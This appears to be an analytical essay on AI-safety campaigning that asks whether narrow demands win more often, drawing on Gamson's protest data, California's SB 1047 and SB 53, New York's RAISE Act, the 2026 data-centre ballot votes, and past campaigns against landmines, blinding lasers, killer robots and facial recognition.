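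For AI campaigners, the case is mostly about tactics, and they have already had a warning about those. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an activist's alleged threat, and both PauseAI and Stop AI, the group he reportedly belonged to, condemned violence. Rogers told Transformer that a radical flank can draw attention to a subject and so help everyone, but that violence can tarnish a whole movement. Leicht expects association with fringe protesters to damage the more respectable AI safety organisations.

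### Coalitions and longer lists

Social Change Lab has also studied AI activism directly. *AI is on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes a small movement split between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction, and calls for more coordination. *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), the organisation's article in Waging Nonviolence, recommends linking the Hollywood writers' strike and wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition to insiders' warnings about existential risk. It argues that most people find the larger danger too abstract without human stories.

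The London march put some of this into practice. Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would decide how AI should be developed, while PauseAI wants a global pause. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the crowd that the groups didn't agree on everything but had all concluded that they wanted to "slow down". Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes marchers who worried about water use, picture-book authors who objected to AI companies copying their work, and a speaker on corporate power who hardly mentioned AI. Few of the marchers seemed to follow industry news closely. The coalition reached people whom a march about superintelligence alone would probably have missed, and it drew about five times as many people as PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind the previous summer.

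A campaign can welcome people with many motives and still make a single demand. PauseAI US accepts anyone worried about AI, for any reason, who agrees with its proposed solutions. But members may disagree later about what counts as winning. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, measuring how willing they were to act on different AI harms. According to Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates*, its research found that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern and was the most likely to prompt protest. PauseAI might therefore recruit well by talking about autonomous weapons, but some of those recruits would presumably be satisfied with a weapons treaty and leave.

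A wider coalition formed around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026)*, published in March. More than 40 organisations endorsed it, among them the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, several parents' groups, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. Its stated purpose is to keep humans in charge of AI. Such a list of supporters can show legislators that the worry extends well beyond people who expect extinction. But no single person can keep humans in charge of AI, so campaigners still have to turn that purpose into demands that someone has the power to grant or refuse.

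Stop the AI Race shows how a clear demand can become a longer list. Trazzi counted 13 groups in the coalition for the July march, and he quoted the writer Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from the kind of groups that oppose data centres. The coalition kept its demand for a conditional pause. By 17 September, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, the marchers wanted a pause until stronger safeguards and international rules existed, a global treaty limiting the capabilities of advanced AI, and an AI state of emergency in San Francisco. They also urged OpenAI and Anthropic employees to leave their jobs.

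The longer list gave more people something to do. A resident of San Francisco has a better chance of influencing Daniel Lurie, the mayor, than of influencing Sam Altman, and an employee can resign without waiting for a treaty. But Altman could no longer satisfy the protesters with one promise, and the conditional commitment that had impressed Sloan in July doesn't appear in Africanews' report. Dozens of people marched in September, compared with more than 200 in July. The September march was on a Thursday and the July one on a Saturday, so the lower turnout doesn't show that the list deterred anyone.

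A list of demands also lets its target grant only the easiest one. San Francisco could declare a state of emergency without affecting any training run, and the mayor could then say he had listened. A coalition can guard against this by agreeing beforehand on which demands it would settle for. PauseAI and Pull the Plug might find that difficult, because a pause ordered by ministers would not give Pull the Plug its citizens' assembly, and a citizens' assembly might vote against a pause.

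## Do narrower demands win more often?

A longer list of demands may make a coalition less likely to win. The sociologist William Gamson tested this idea, among many others, in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). In *Was It Worth the Effort?*, Giugni (1998) still considered the book perhaps the most systematic study of what makes protest movements succeed.

### Gamson's 53 groups

Gamson randomly selected 53 of the hundreds of American protest groups that existed between 1800 and 1945. Many of the 53 were trade unions. He compared their aims, organisation and tactics with what became of them.

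Gamson measured success by whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman for the people it represented, and by whether those people gained new advantages during the campaign or its aftermath. He called acceptance without advantages co-optation, as when a government gives campaigners seats on a committee and then changes nothing. PauseAI's campaign against Google DeepMind looks more like the reverse, because Google published more about its testing but doesn't appear to have accepted PauseAI as a negotiating partner.

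Fuller (2005), in *What Works?*, reports that 49% of the groups succeeded by the second measure, winning most or all of the new advantages they sought.

According to Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, Gamson found that single-issue groups succeeded more often than groups with several issues. Groups that wanted to displace their opponents did worse than groups that only wanted something from them. For example, Fuller writes that labour organisations seeking concessions from employers had some success, while early ones that wanted workers to take over the companies had none.

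Neither finding is quite about narrow demands. A worldwide ban on superintelligence is a single issue but about as broad as a demand can be. A group with five issues could also ask for something very small on each.

The finding about displacement is more relevant, but it is unclear which AI campaigns it covers. In *The success of protest groups*, Steedly and Foley (1979) reanalysed Gamson's data and concluded that groups threatening to replace or destroy established groups usually fail. A ban on superintelligence would destroy a startup founded only to build it, but a company that earns its money from ordinary chatbots could survive. PauseAI doesn't want to take over either company, so it isn't much like a revolutionary party or a union that wants to own the factory.

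Gamson's measure of new advantages also favours groups that ask for little, because it compares what a group got with what it wanted. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* gives an example of the influence such a measure can miss. From 1934 the Townsend Movement demanded $200 a month for every American aged 60 or older, paid for by a sales tax. It never got this, but it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935, which provided financial help for the elderly. A group that asked only for a small pension and got it would have counted as a success, even if it had done less for old people.

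The sample is also small. With 27 single-issue groups and 26 multi-issue groups, for example, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points between their success rates, even if the number of issues made no difference. The gap would normally have to reach about 27 points to count as statistically significant, or something like 17 wins among the single-issue groups and nine among the others.

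Steedly and Foley reanalysed the 53 groups with methods that consider several factors at once, which Gamson's simple tables couldn't do. They found that not trying to displace anyone mattered most for success, followed by having many allies, avoiding internal splits, having specific and limited goals, and being willing to impose sanctions on opponents. This finding is the most direct support in the data for narrow demands, but it ranks them fourth out of five factors. Their models explained most of the variation in success, but a model with many factors can fit 53 cases fairly easily.

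Mirowsky and Ross concluded in 1981 that a group's own characteristics, especially its beliefs and goals, mattered more to its success than outside support or circumstances.

### Goldstone's objection

Jack Goldstone, another sociologist, disagreed with nearly all of this. In 1980 he reanalysed the same groups using a stochastic model, which treats success as an event with some chance of happening at any given time. He found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on whether or when it succeeded. He thought broad national crises mattered much more.

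Giugni's account of Eastern Europe in 1989 shows how this could happen. In January, 150 to 200 people joined a protest in Leipzig, in East Germany. From mid-October, between 110,000 and 450,000 marched there every Monday. They won a far larger change than most protesters ask for, but Gorbachev's reforms and the cracks in the alliance of Communist states had already weakened the government. A researcher who looked only at the protesters' demands would struggle to explain why they won in 1989 and not in 1979.

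Gamson replied to Goldstone in the same year. Steedly and Foley joined the argument, and Goldstone returned to it. Giugni writes that they argued mostly about method. Other critics had already questioned how Gamson defined a group, how he measured success and whether he could treat the groups as independent, since one union's victory might well have helped the next. Gamson reprinted several of the reanalyses in the second edition of his book and wrote that the exchange had shown contrasting approaches to sociology in general.

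The most useful later test is by Frey and colleagues (1992), who ran the analysis on Gamson's original data, a version with Goldstone's changes, and a version with their own changes. Groups that tried to displace their opponents, or that split into factions, were still less likely to win new advantages. The finding about displacement therefore seems fairly solid, but the one about single issues is less certain, and Giugni doesn't list it among Frey and colleagues' results.

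If Goldstone was even partly right, AI campaigners should worry less about how broad their demand is and more about being ready when a crisis comes. PauseAI UK already plans for this. But a crisis can help a narrow demand as well as a broad one, and a frightened government may grant whichever is easier.

One lesson in FutureEd's advocacy guide, *Science of Advocacy* (2019), is called "The Hardest Changes to Secure Are the Modest Ones". This could be true if a small change gives supporters little reason to fight for it, while opponents resist it out of fear of what comes next.

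### Two bills from one senator

California offers a closer comparison, because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, introduced a broader AI safety bill and then a narrower one, and both reached Governor Gavin Newsom. Wiener introduced the broader bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed the narrower bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

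Both bills concerned models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in PauseAI's 2024 proposal. SB 1047 applied only if the training also cost over $100 million. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The main provisions compare as follows.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, keep the ability to shut the model down, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of such harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
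| Liability | Attorney general could sue; where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | Attorney general can sue; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor, from 2026 | None |
| Public disclosure | Redacted safety plan and audit report | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
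| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees who work on the most serious risks |

"Critical harm" in SB 1047 meant disasters such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

The biggest difference is in the first row. Under SB 1047, the state could have argued in court that a company had been careless or should never have released its model. Under SB 53, a company largely writes its own safety rules, and the state can punish it for breaking them, failing to publish them or misleading people about the risks. A company that writes weak rules can therefore comply with the law by following them.

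Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes SB 53 as more limited than SB 1047, and most people who care about AI risk would agree. But SB 53 is broader in at least one respect, because it requires a public report with each new model and SB 1047 didn't. That report resembles what PauseAI wanted from Google.

Opponents of SB 1047 included OpenAI, Google, Meta, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Its supporters included Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic did not fully endorse the bill, but told Newsom that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

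Opposition to SB 53 was milder, and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead, and some trade associations and investors opposed the bill. Wiener later told a conference that such opposition was healthy because it showed the legislation was "actually doing something", according to Broadband Breakfast.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 suggest that he didn't simply want a narrower bill. He complained that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even basic functions, regardless of the setting. When he signed SB 53, he said it struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive.

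But SB 53 also covers only the largest models, so Newsom's first complaint applied to it about as much as to the bill he vetoed and probably wasn't decisive. Broadband Breakfast attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections. If that is right, SB 53's lower cost to companies probably helped it, as defenders of narrow demands would expect.

### What else changed in a year

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because several other things changed between the two bills.

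When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise the state on what to do instead. In June 2025 the group published a report recommending more transparency, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and independent checks on companies' claims. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow much of it. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had requested from a group co-led by Fei-Fei Li, a well-known critic of SB 1047. He might have signed a somewhat broader bill if the experts had recommended one.

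The two bills also changed in opposite directions before they reached his desk. In August 2024, Wiener narrowed SB 1047 by removing a proposed new regulator and limiting the state's power to penalise companies before any harm had occurred. The changes more or less won over Anthropic, but not OpenAI, Google or Meta, and they didn't prevent the veto. SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster in early 2025, and Wiener added the safety frameworks and reports that summer. Expanding a narrow bill may attract less opposition than cutting back a broad one, even if the final texts are similar, because opponents have less time to organise and haven't already promised to fight it.

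Companies' compliance costs had also changed. The EU's AI Act had begun to apply to the largest developers, so they already had to document much of what SB 53 requires. Several were also voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, as they had promised in Seoul. A disclosure law adds little to a company's costs if it only has to publish in California what it has already written for the EU.

Politics had changed since 2024, but not every change favoured SB 53. The Senate's rejection of a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025 left states free to act, but a month later the industry launched its $100 million political network. Its backers included the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. SB 53 became law even though the industry was better prepared to punish politicians than it had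 been in 2024, which makes it somewhat more likely that the bill's modest contents helped.

The outcome also depended heavily on the governor. The legislature passed both bills, and a different governor might have signed both, in which case the pair would have suggested that narrowness made no difference.

Wiener doesn't seem to think the smaller law is the most that California could do. According to Broadband Breakfast, he predicted that provisions on outside audits could return under the next governor.

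### New York's route to a similar law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* describes it as a transparency bill that the industry fiercely opposed. As passed, the bill would also have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

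Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after its sponsors agreed to replace much of the text with language close to California's. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors kept the requirement to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and the revised law also creates an office to oversee developers.

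New York's legislators therefore asked for a broader law than SB 53 and got a slightly stronger one. This suggests that opening with a broad demand can be reasonable, at least where the governor can negotiate changes. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it, but California's governor has to sign or veto the bill as passed. Asking for too much may therefore be riskier in California, whatever the bill is about.

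But Hochul also had SB 53 as a model, which Newsom hadn't had in 2024. Companies would have struggled to call a law unworkable if it mostly repeated one they were about to obey. On 11 December, shortly before Hochul signed, President Trump also added to the pressure from Washington by issuing an executive order discouraging state AI rules. She may have preferred the California text for either reason, and it is hard to know whether a narrower bill would have produced the same law or an even weaker one.

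### The data centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, communities in ten states voted on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models, among other things. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, report that opponents of data centres won 44 of 45 votes. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* gives the same count, with two results to come. Lower figures from other outlets mostly reflect earlier counts or different ways of counting.

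Some headlines made the votes sound more sweeping than they were. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) found six or more outright bans. Many of the other measures were narrower. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that some applied only to facilities above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of electrical demand, or lasted for a limited period, such as 180 days. Others required officials to get voters' approval before a project could proceed. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

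This variety should make the votes a good test of whether narrower demands win more often, but every proposal won except one in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. The Harwood proposal was one of the mildest on any ballot. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that it would only have required the local government to hold public hearings before approving very large industrial projects.

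If there were exactly six bans, all six won, as did 38 of the 39 other measures. The size of the majorities doesn't favour the narrow measures either. Bans received 76% in Urbana, 77% in Hubbard, nearly 77% in Upper Sandusky and about two thirds in Piqua, all in Ohio. Across all the measures, 77% of voters opposed data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). At least in these places, voters seem to have been about as willing to forbid data centres as to limit them.

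Many of the 45 measures were also related, so they can't be treated as 45 separate tests. Gardner (2026) points out in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* that 21 of them were in Ohio. Four of those were zoning changes in one town, Wilmington, where voters rejected all four by about the same margin. Nine Ohio communities used versions of a proposal by one group, Conserve Ohio, which hopes to put a statewide limit on the ballot in 2027.

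### Why these votes were easy to win

Campaigners didn't have to persuade many people that data centres were a problem. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told the news outlet Capital B that people nearly always mention utility bills and data centres when organisers ask what worries them. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites an October poll in which 55% of Ohio adults opposed building data centres in their communities. People can see and hear a data centre, and they worry that it will raise their electricity bills, which isn't true of a missing model card.

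The Urbana voters who disliked data centres could also grant the demand themselves, whereas Wiener needed both houses of a legislature and a governor to approve his bill.

Voters gave up little by rejecting data centres. A town that bans them can still use AI models running in another state, although it may lose tax revenue and construction jobs. Companies can often build elsewhere. In many cases, state law protects projects that officials have already approved, so voters could restrict future buildings without taking much from existing owners. National Law Review predicts that those owners will benefit, because limits on new centres reduce competition and may raise rents.

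More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and citizens usually start one only where they expect a decent chance of winning. Places where people don't care about data centres, or would welcome one, were less likely to hold a vote. *Movement Emergence and Success* mentions a study of 20 communities facing risky projects, only one of which produced a protest movement. A study of ballot measures would cover places much more like that one than like the other 19.

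Money doesn't seem to have made much difference. Data Center Resistance, an opposition group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in exaggerating the ratio, but even a much lower one would mean that the companies spent more and still lost nearly everywhere.

### Much opposition, little effect on catastrophic risk

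Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write for the Center for AI Safety, argue that the data centre votes may do little to reduce catastrophic risk. A local limit restricts a building but doesn't regulate what people do with the models inside it. If a company moves a planned data centre from Ohio to another state, it can train the same model there with no more testing than before. A 25-megawatt cap also applies equally to a centre that streams films and one that trains a frontier model.

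Enough local limits could still slow AI development by making computing power scarcer. After the elections, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). That would be a far bigger effect than any safety report has had. But the estimate is for moratoria that governments might impose, not for the votes themselves, and a short delay to 45% of planned capacity is much less than a 45% cut. Politico, quoted in The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026), thinks the results are unlikely to stop data centres from spreading but could make them more expensive to build.

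Many of the winners weren't trying to prevent a catastrophe. Angela Huffman of Farm Action, who helped lead the opposition in Upper Sandusky, says she objects to tax incentives for developers and to how little say local people have, not to AI itself. By her own standard, the ban was a clear success. But a safety campaigner would be wrong to count it as a win for AI safety, since winning a vote easily doesn't show that the ban helped with that goal.

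Faced with bans, the industry offered something closer to what campaigners for disclosure ask for. Infrastructure for America, which represents data centre companies, announced a voluntary pledge on transparency, investment in local communities and avoiding extra strain on power and water supplies. The companies were perhaps hoping that other towns would then accept them.

### What the evidence can say about cause

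Giugni says the main difficulty in this field is establishing whether a campaign caused an outcome, even when its effect seems obvious. In 1995 Greenpeace called for a boycott of Shell to stop it from sinking the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation. Drivers avoided Shell's petrol stations, particularly in Germany, and the company gave in within weeks. Few narrow campaigns have a clearer result, but Giugni notes that somebody else, such as a politician, might have persuaded Shell.

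Comparing many groups, as Gamson did, reduces the risk of being misled by one lucky case, but it can't show what would have happened if the same group had demanded something else. Groups choose their demands, and a group with powerful allies may keep its demands modest because those allies insist on it. If it then wins, the allies may be the reason, not the modest demands. Steedly and Foley's reanalysis gives some reason to suspect this, since alliances mattered more than specific and limited goals.

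The two California bills had the same sponsor, legislature and governor, which rules out many explanations that could account for differences among Gamson's groups. But two bills are a small sample, and between them the experts' report came out and the companies' positions and the EU's rules changed. The bills' outcomes are consistent with the theory that narrowness helped, but also with several others.

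In the data centre votes, many places decided on measures of different scope on the same day. Almost all the measures succeeded, so the votes can't show much about why some demands win and others lose. They do show that a demand doesn't have to be narrow to win when the public already agrees with it and can decide the matter directly. Most AI safety demands go to a chief executive or a legislature, where neither condition holds.

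State legislatures could provide a better test. Researchers could collect every AI safety bill introduced over several years, including those that died in committee, and rate how much of the danger each one originally covered. They could then compare bills by the same sponsor in the same session, when the governor and the companies' positions would be much the same. They would also have to record how much of each bill survived. Otherwise, the RAISE Act would count as a victory for the broad bill that New York's legislature first passed.

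## What campaigns on weapons, facial recognition and electronics asked for and won

AI safety laws are too new to show what becomes of a demand after ten or twenty years, but some campaigns against other technologies are old enough. Their organisers also had to choose between a ban and a set of rules, and to decide what to do when a powerful government or company refused.

### Landmines

In October 1992, six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They wanted governments to stop using, making, stockpiling and transferring antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. They also wanted more money for clearing mines and helping survivors.

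The campaign demanded a total ban, but only on antipersonnel mines. It could have asked for less, such as tightening the 1980 protocol on where and how armies could lay mines. Campaigners thought such rules had failed. Soldiers and rebels often laid mines without mapping them, and the mines went on killing farmers and children long after the fighting stopped. A ban would also be easier to check, since any newly laid antipersonnel mine would break it. A broader ban would have included the mines that armies use against tanks and trucks, which generals valued more and which were less dangerous to people on foot.

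Governments first tried to strengthen the 1980 protocol, which is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In May 1996 they agreed to stricter rules, such as requiring mines to be detectable, but not to a ban. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. The willing governments negotiated it outside the CCW, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States' demands included an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. The other governments refused, and the United States didn't sign.

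In December 1997, five years after the campaign began, 122 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty. By leaving a forum where every country had a veto, the campaign got nearly everything it asked for from most of the world, but nothing binding from several of the countries with the largest armies. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas were among those that stayed out.

The treaty doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines or mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. It also doesn't cover cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that often fail to explode on impact and later kill people much as mines do. Governments banned cluster munitions in a separate treaty in 2008, but the biggest military powers didn't join that one either.

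Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty may also have influenced some countries that have not joined. The United States, for example, used hardly any antipersonnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, though in November 2024 it approved supplying them to Ukraine.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. All five border Russia, which had never joined and had laid mines across Ukraine. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, or when the war ends if the country is at war by then. Ukraine was already at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the text has no provision for that.

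About 160 countries remain members, but the withdrawals show a weakness in a ban that leaves out the country its members fear most. The countries that withdrew had given up the weapon when they felt safe, and they wanted it back once they felt threatened. Governments that agreed to pause frontier AI without China or the United States would probably be tempted to withdraw for the same reason.

### Blinding lasers

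Governments banned blinding laser weapons in October 1995, through the same consensus forum that failed to ban landmines a few months later. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the subject in 1986, and the Red Cross had held expert meetings on it. Human Rights Watch joined later with a public campaign and now says it led the effort.

Campaigners asked for a ban on lasers meant to blind people permanently. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and any of these might damage someone's eyes by accident, so the protocol covers only weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It forbids countries to use or transfer them but doesn't expressly forbid making them. Lasers that dazzle people temporarily are still legal, as are lasers aimed at an enemy's optical equipment.

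With those exceptions, the Pentagon dropped its opposition. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the protocol. They thought the weapon was cruel and saw little military use for it, whereas many armies still relied on landmines in 1996.

Governments adopted the ban before armies had put the weapon into general use, which makes it an attractive precedent for anyone who wants to ban superintelligence before somebody builds it. But governments gave up something they barely wanted, whereas many politicians and executives expect enormous benefits from more powerful AI.

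### Killer robots

Several of the people behind these bans went on to campaign against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human approving each strike. One was Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the landmine campaign. IPS's *Global Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Will Sidestep Landmines* (2013) reported that the new coalition would follow the model of the landmine and laser campaigns, which Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch confirmed.

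The launch statement, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using such weapons. It wanted governments to do this through a treaty and through their own laws. The campaign gave several reasons for a ban:

- machines lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh whether an attack is proportionate;
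- nobody could say whether the commander, the programmer or a manufacturer was responsible for an unlawful killing;
- countries that had shown restraint might feel forced to join an arms race;
- governments might go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers would die.

Only the first of these would go away if the technology improved. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn campaigners against relying on it. The argument that a weapon can't distinguish civilians from soldiers worked well against landmines, which will never be able to. But once someone builds an autonomous weapon that can, the same argument implies that it is acceptable. Rosert and Sauer would rather start from human dignity, which doesn't depend on how accurate the weapon is. Williams said at the launch that letting machines make life-or-death decisions crossed a moral line, so the campaign had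 both arguments from the start.

### Why the definition is difficult

An antipersonnel mine is easy to recognize by sight. An autonomous weapon is much harder to identify because, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, it is defined by what it does, not how it looks. A drone whose operator chooses every target becomes an autonomous weapon if a programmer installs software that chooses the targets instead, and an inspector looking at the airframe might see no difference.

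The usual definitions also cover more than most people expect. Human Rights Watch describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. Ships already carry guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and few governments would give those up. A very literal reading could even include landmines, which have a crude sensor and no human input once buried.

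Rosert and Sauer concluded that the landmine model didn't suit autonomous weapons. According to IFSH's *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, they argue that governments can't ban these weapons as a category and should instead require meaningful human control over the critical steps in choosing and attacking a target. This would avoid having to decide which machines are killer robots, but governments would need to agree on what counts as meaningful control. A commander who approves a computer's suggestions every few seconds might satisfy a loose version of the rule.

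The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, has changed its demand along similar lines. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. This demand is narrower than the 2013 one, since a gun that shoots down missiles could stay in service under restrictions, but it is also harder to explain in a few words.

### Thirteen years of talks

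The campaign against killer robots has run for far longer than the landmine campaign took to get a treaty. CCW members began discussing these weapons in 2014. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that campaigners against landmines left the CCW after one failed review conference, in 1996, and campaigners against cluster munitions left after one failed attempt, in 2006. When the article appeared, opponents of killer robots had stayed through two conference cycles covering ten years, partly because the pandemic disrupted the talks.

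The second of those cycles ended in 2021 with no agreement to negotiate. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, of using the consensus rule to block the majority. In November 2023, members agreed to work until 2026 on the possible elements of an instrument, but did not agree to negotiate one. That month, 164 countries voted in committee for the first General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). The General Assembly can pass resolutions without consensus, but they aren't binding.

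By 2026 the campaign's immediate demand was quite small. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) asked governments to spend one year negotiating a binding agreement. A government that agreed to negotiate could still dispute every clause and refuse to join at the end. The campaign counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules, and over 70 ready to start from a text the CCW's expert group had drafted. That text didn't cover weapons that target people, so the campaign planned to raise a ban on them, its most important prohibition, during the negotiations.

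The expert group finished its work in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the final report significantly watered down, though it still left room for a decision in November.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ran overnight into Saturday the 21st. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, and a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates changed the text. On Friday and into the night, the protocol's supporters accepted first an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts, then an instrument whose legal force was left open. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".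 By 3:30 in the morning, delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed "prohibitions and restrictions".

Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but news reports give a similar account. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries favoured binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a Guardian report, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding text. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans had sought a compromise while Russia deliberately obstructed the talks.

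The members now have until 2028 to produce a result, binding or not, and any one of them can block it. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the agreement to keep talking a significant achievement but admitted that it could also be seen pessimistically.

Asking only for negotiations to begin didn't help much, because Russia could see that they were supposed to end in binding rules and treated the request as a first step toward a treaty. AI companies may be just as suspicious when PauseAI asks for test results.

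Another route is Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the members, currently 65 of 128, have the UN secretary-general convene a negotiating conference. Stop Killer Robots counts 66 members as ready to negotiate from the draft text. That would be just enough, but some of them may not be willing to negotiate over the objections of the United States and Russia. Governments could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for landmines.

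Either way, they might end up with a treaty that the main developers of autonomous weapons don't sign. The landmine treaty did a lot of good without the great powers, because many of the countries that joined had mines to destroy or clear. A treaty on autonomous weapons might achieve less if most of its members weren't going to build them anyway. It could still stigmatise the weapons and stop members from buying or hosting them.

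### Facial recognition

Campaigners against facial recognition in the United States got their first big ban much faster. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors took up a proposal in January 2019 and passed it in May by eight votes to one. The law barred city departments, including the police, from using software that identifies people from their faces. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other local groups had pushed for it.

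The same ordinance allowed departments to use other surveillance tools, such as licence plate readers, if the supervisors approved a policy for each. Supporters thought facial recognition was different because it would let the police follow people through a city without their knowledge, and because people can't easily change or hide their faces. The ban also required little change, since the police said they weren't using the software at the time.

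Oakland, Boston and more than a dozen other places passed bans over the next two years. Most applied only to local government, so shops, landlords and federal agents in San Francisco could still scan faces. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 and also banned private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public. The local bans did not bind police forces elsewhere, and The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco had asked outside agencies to run searches for them.

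Campaigners also targeted the companies. In May 2018 the ACLU and dozens of other groups asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition, its facial recognition service, to governments. That July the ACLU used Rekognition to compare photographs of members of Congress with arrest photographs, and the service wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon disputed the test and kept selling the service to governments. It changed its mind in June 2020, during the nationwide protests that followed a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd two weeks earlier.

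Three companies acted within a few days of each other. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of Rekognition and said it hoped Congress would use the time to write rules. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. The earlier campaign had given the companies a demand they could grant quickly, but despite two years of pressure, Amazon didn't act until after the murder and the protests. This fits the view that campaigners should have a proposal ready when a crisis comes.

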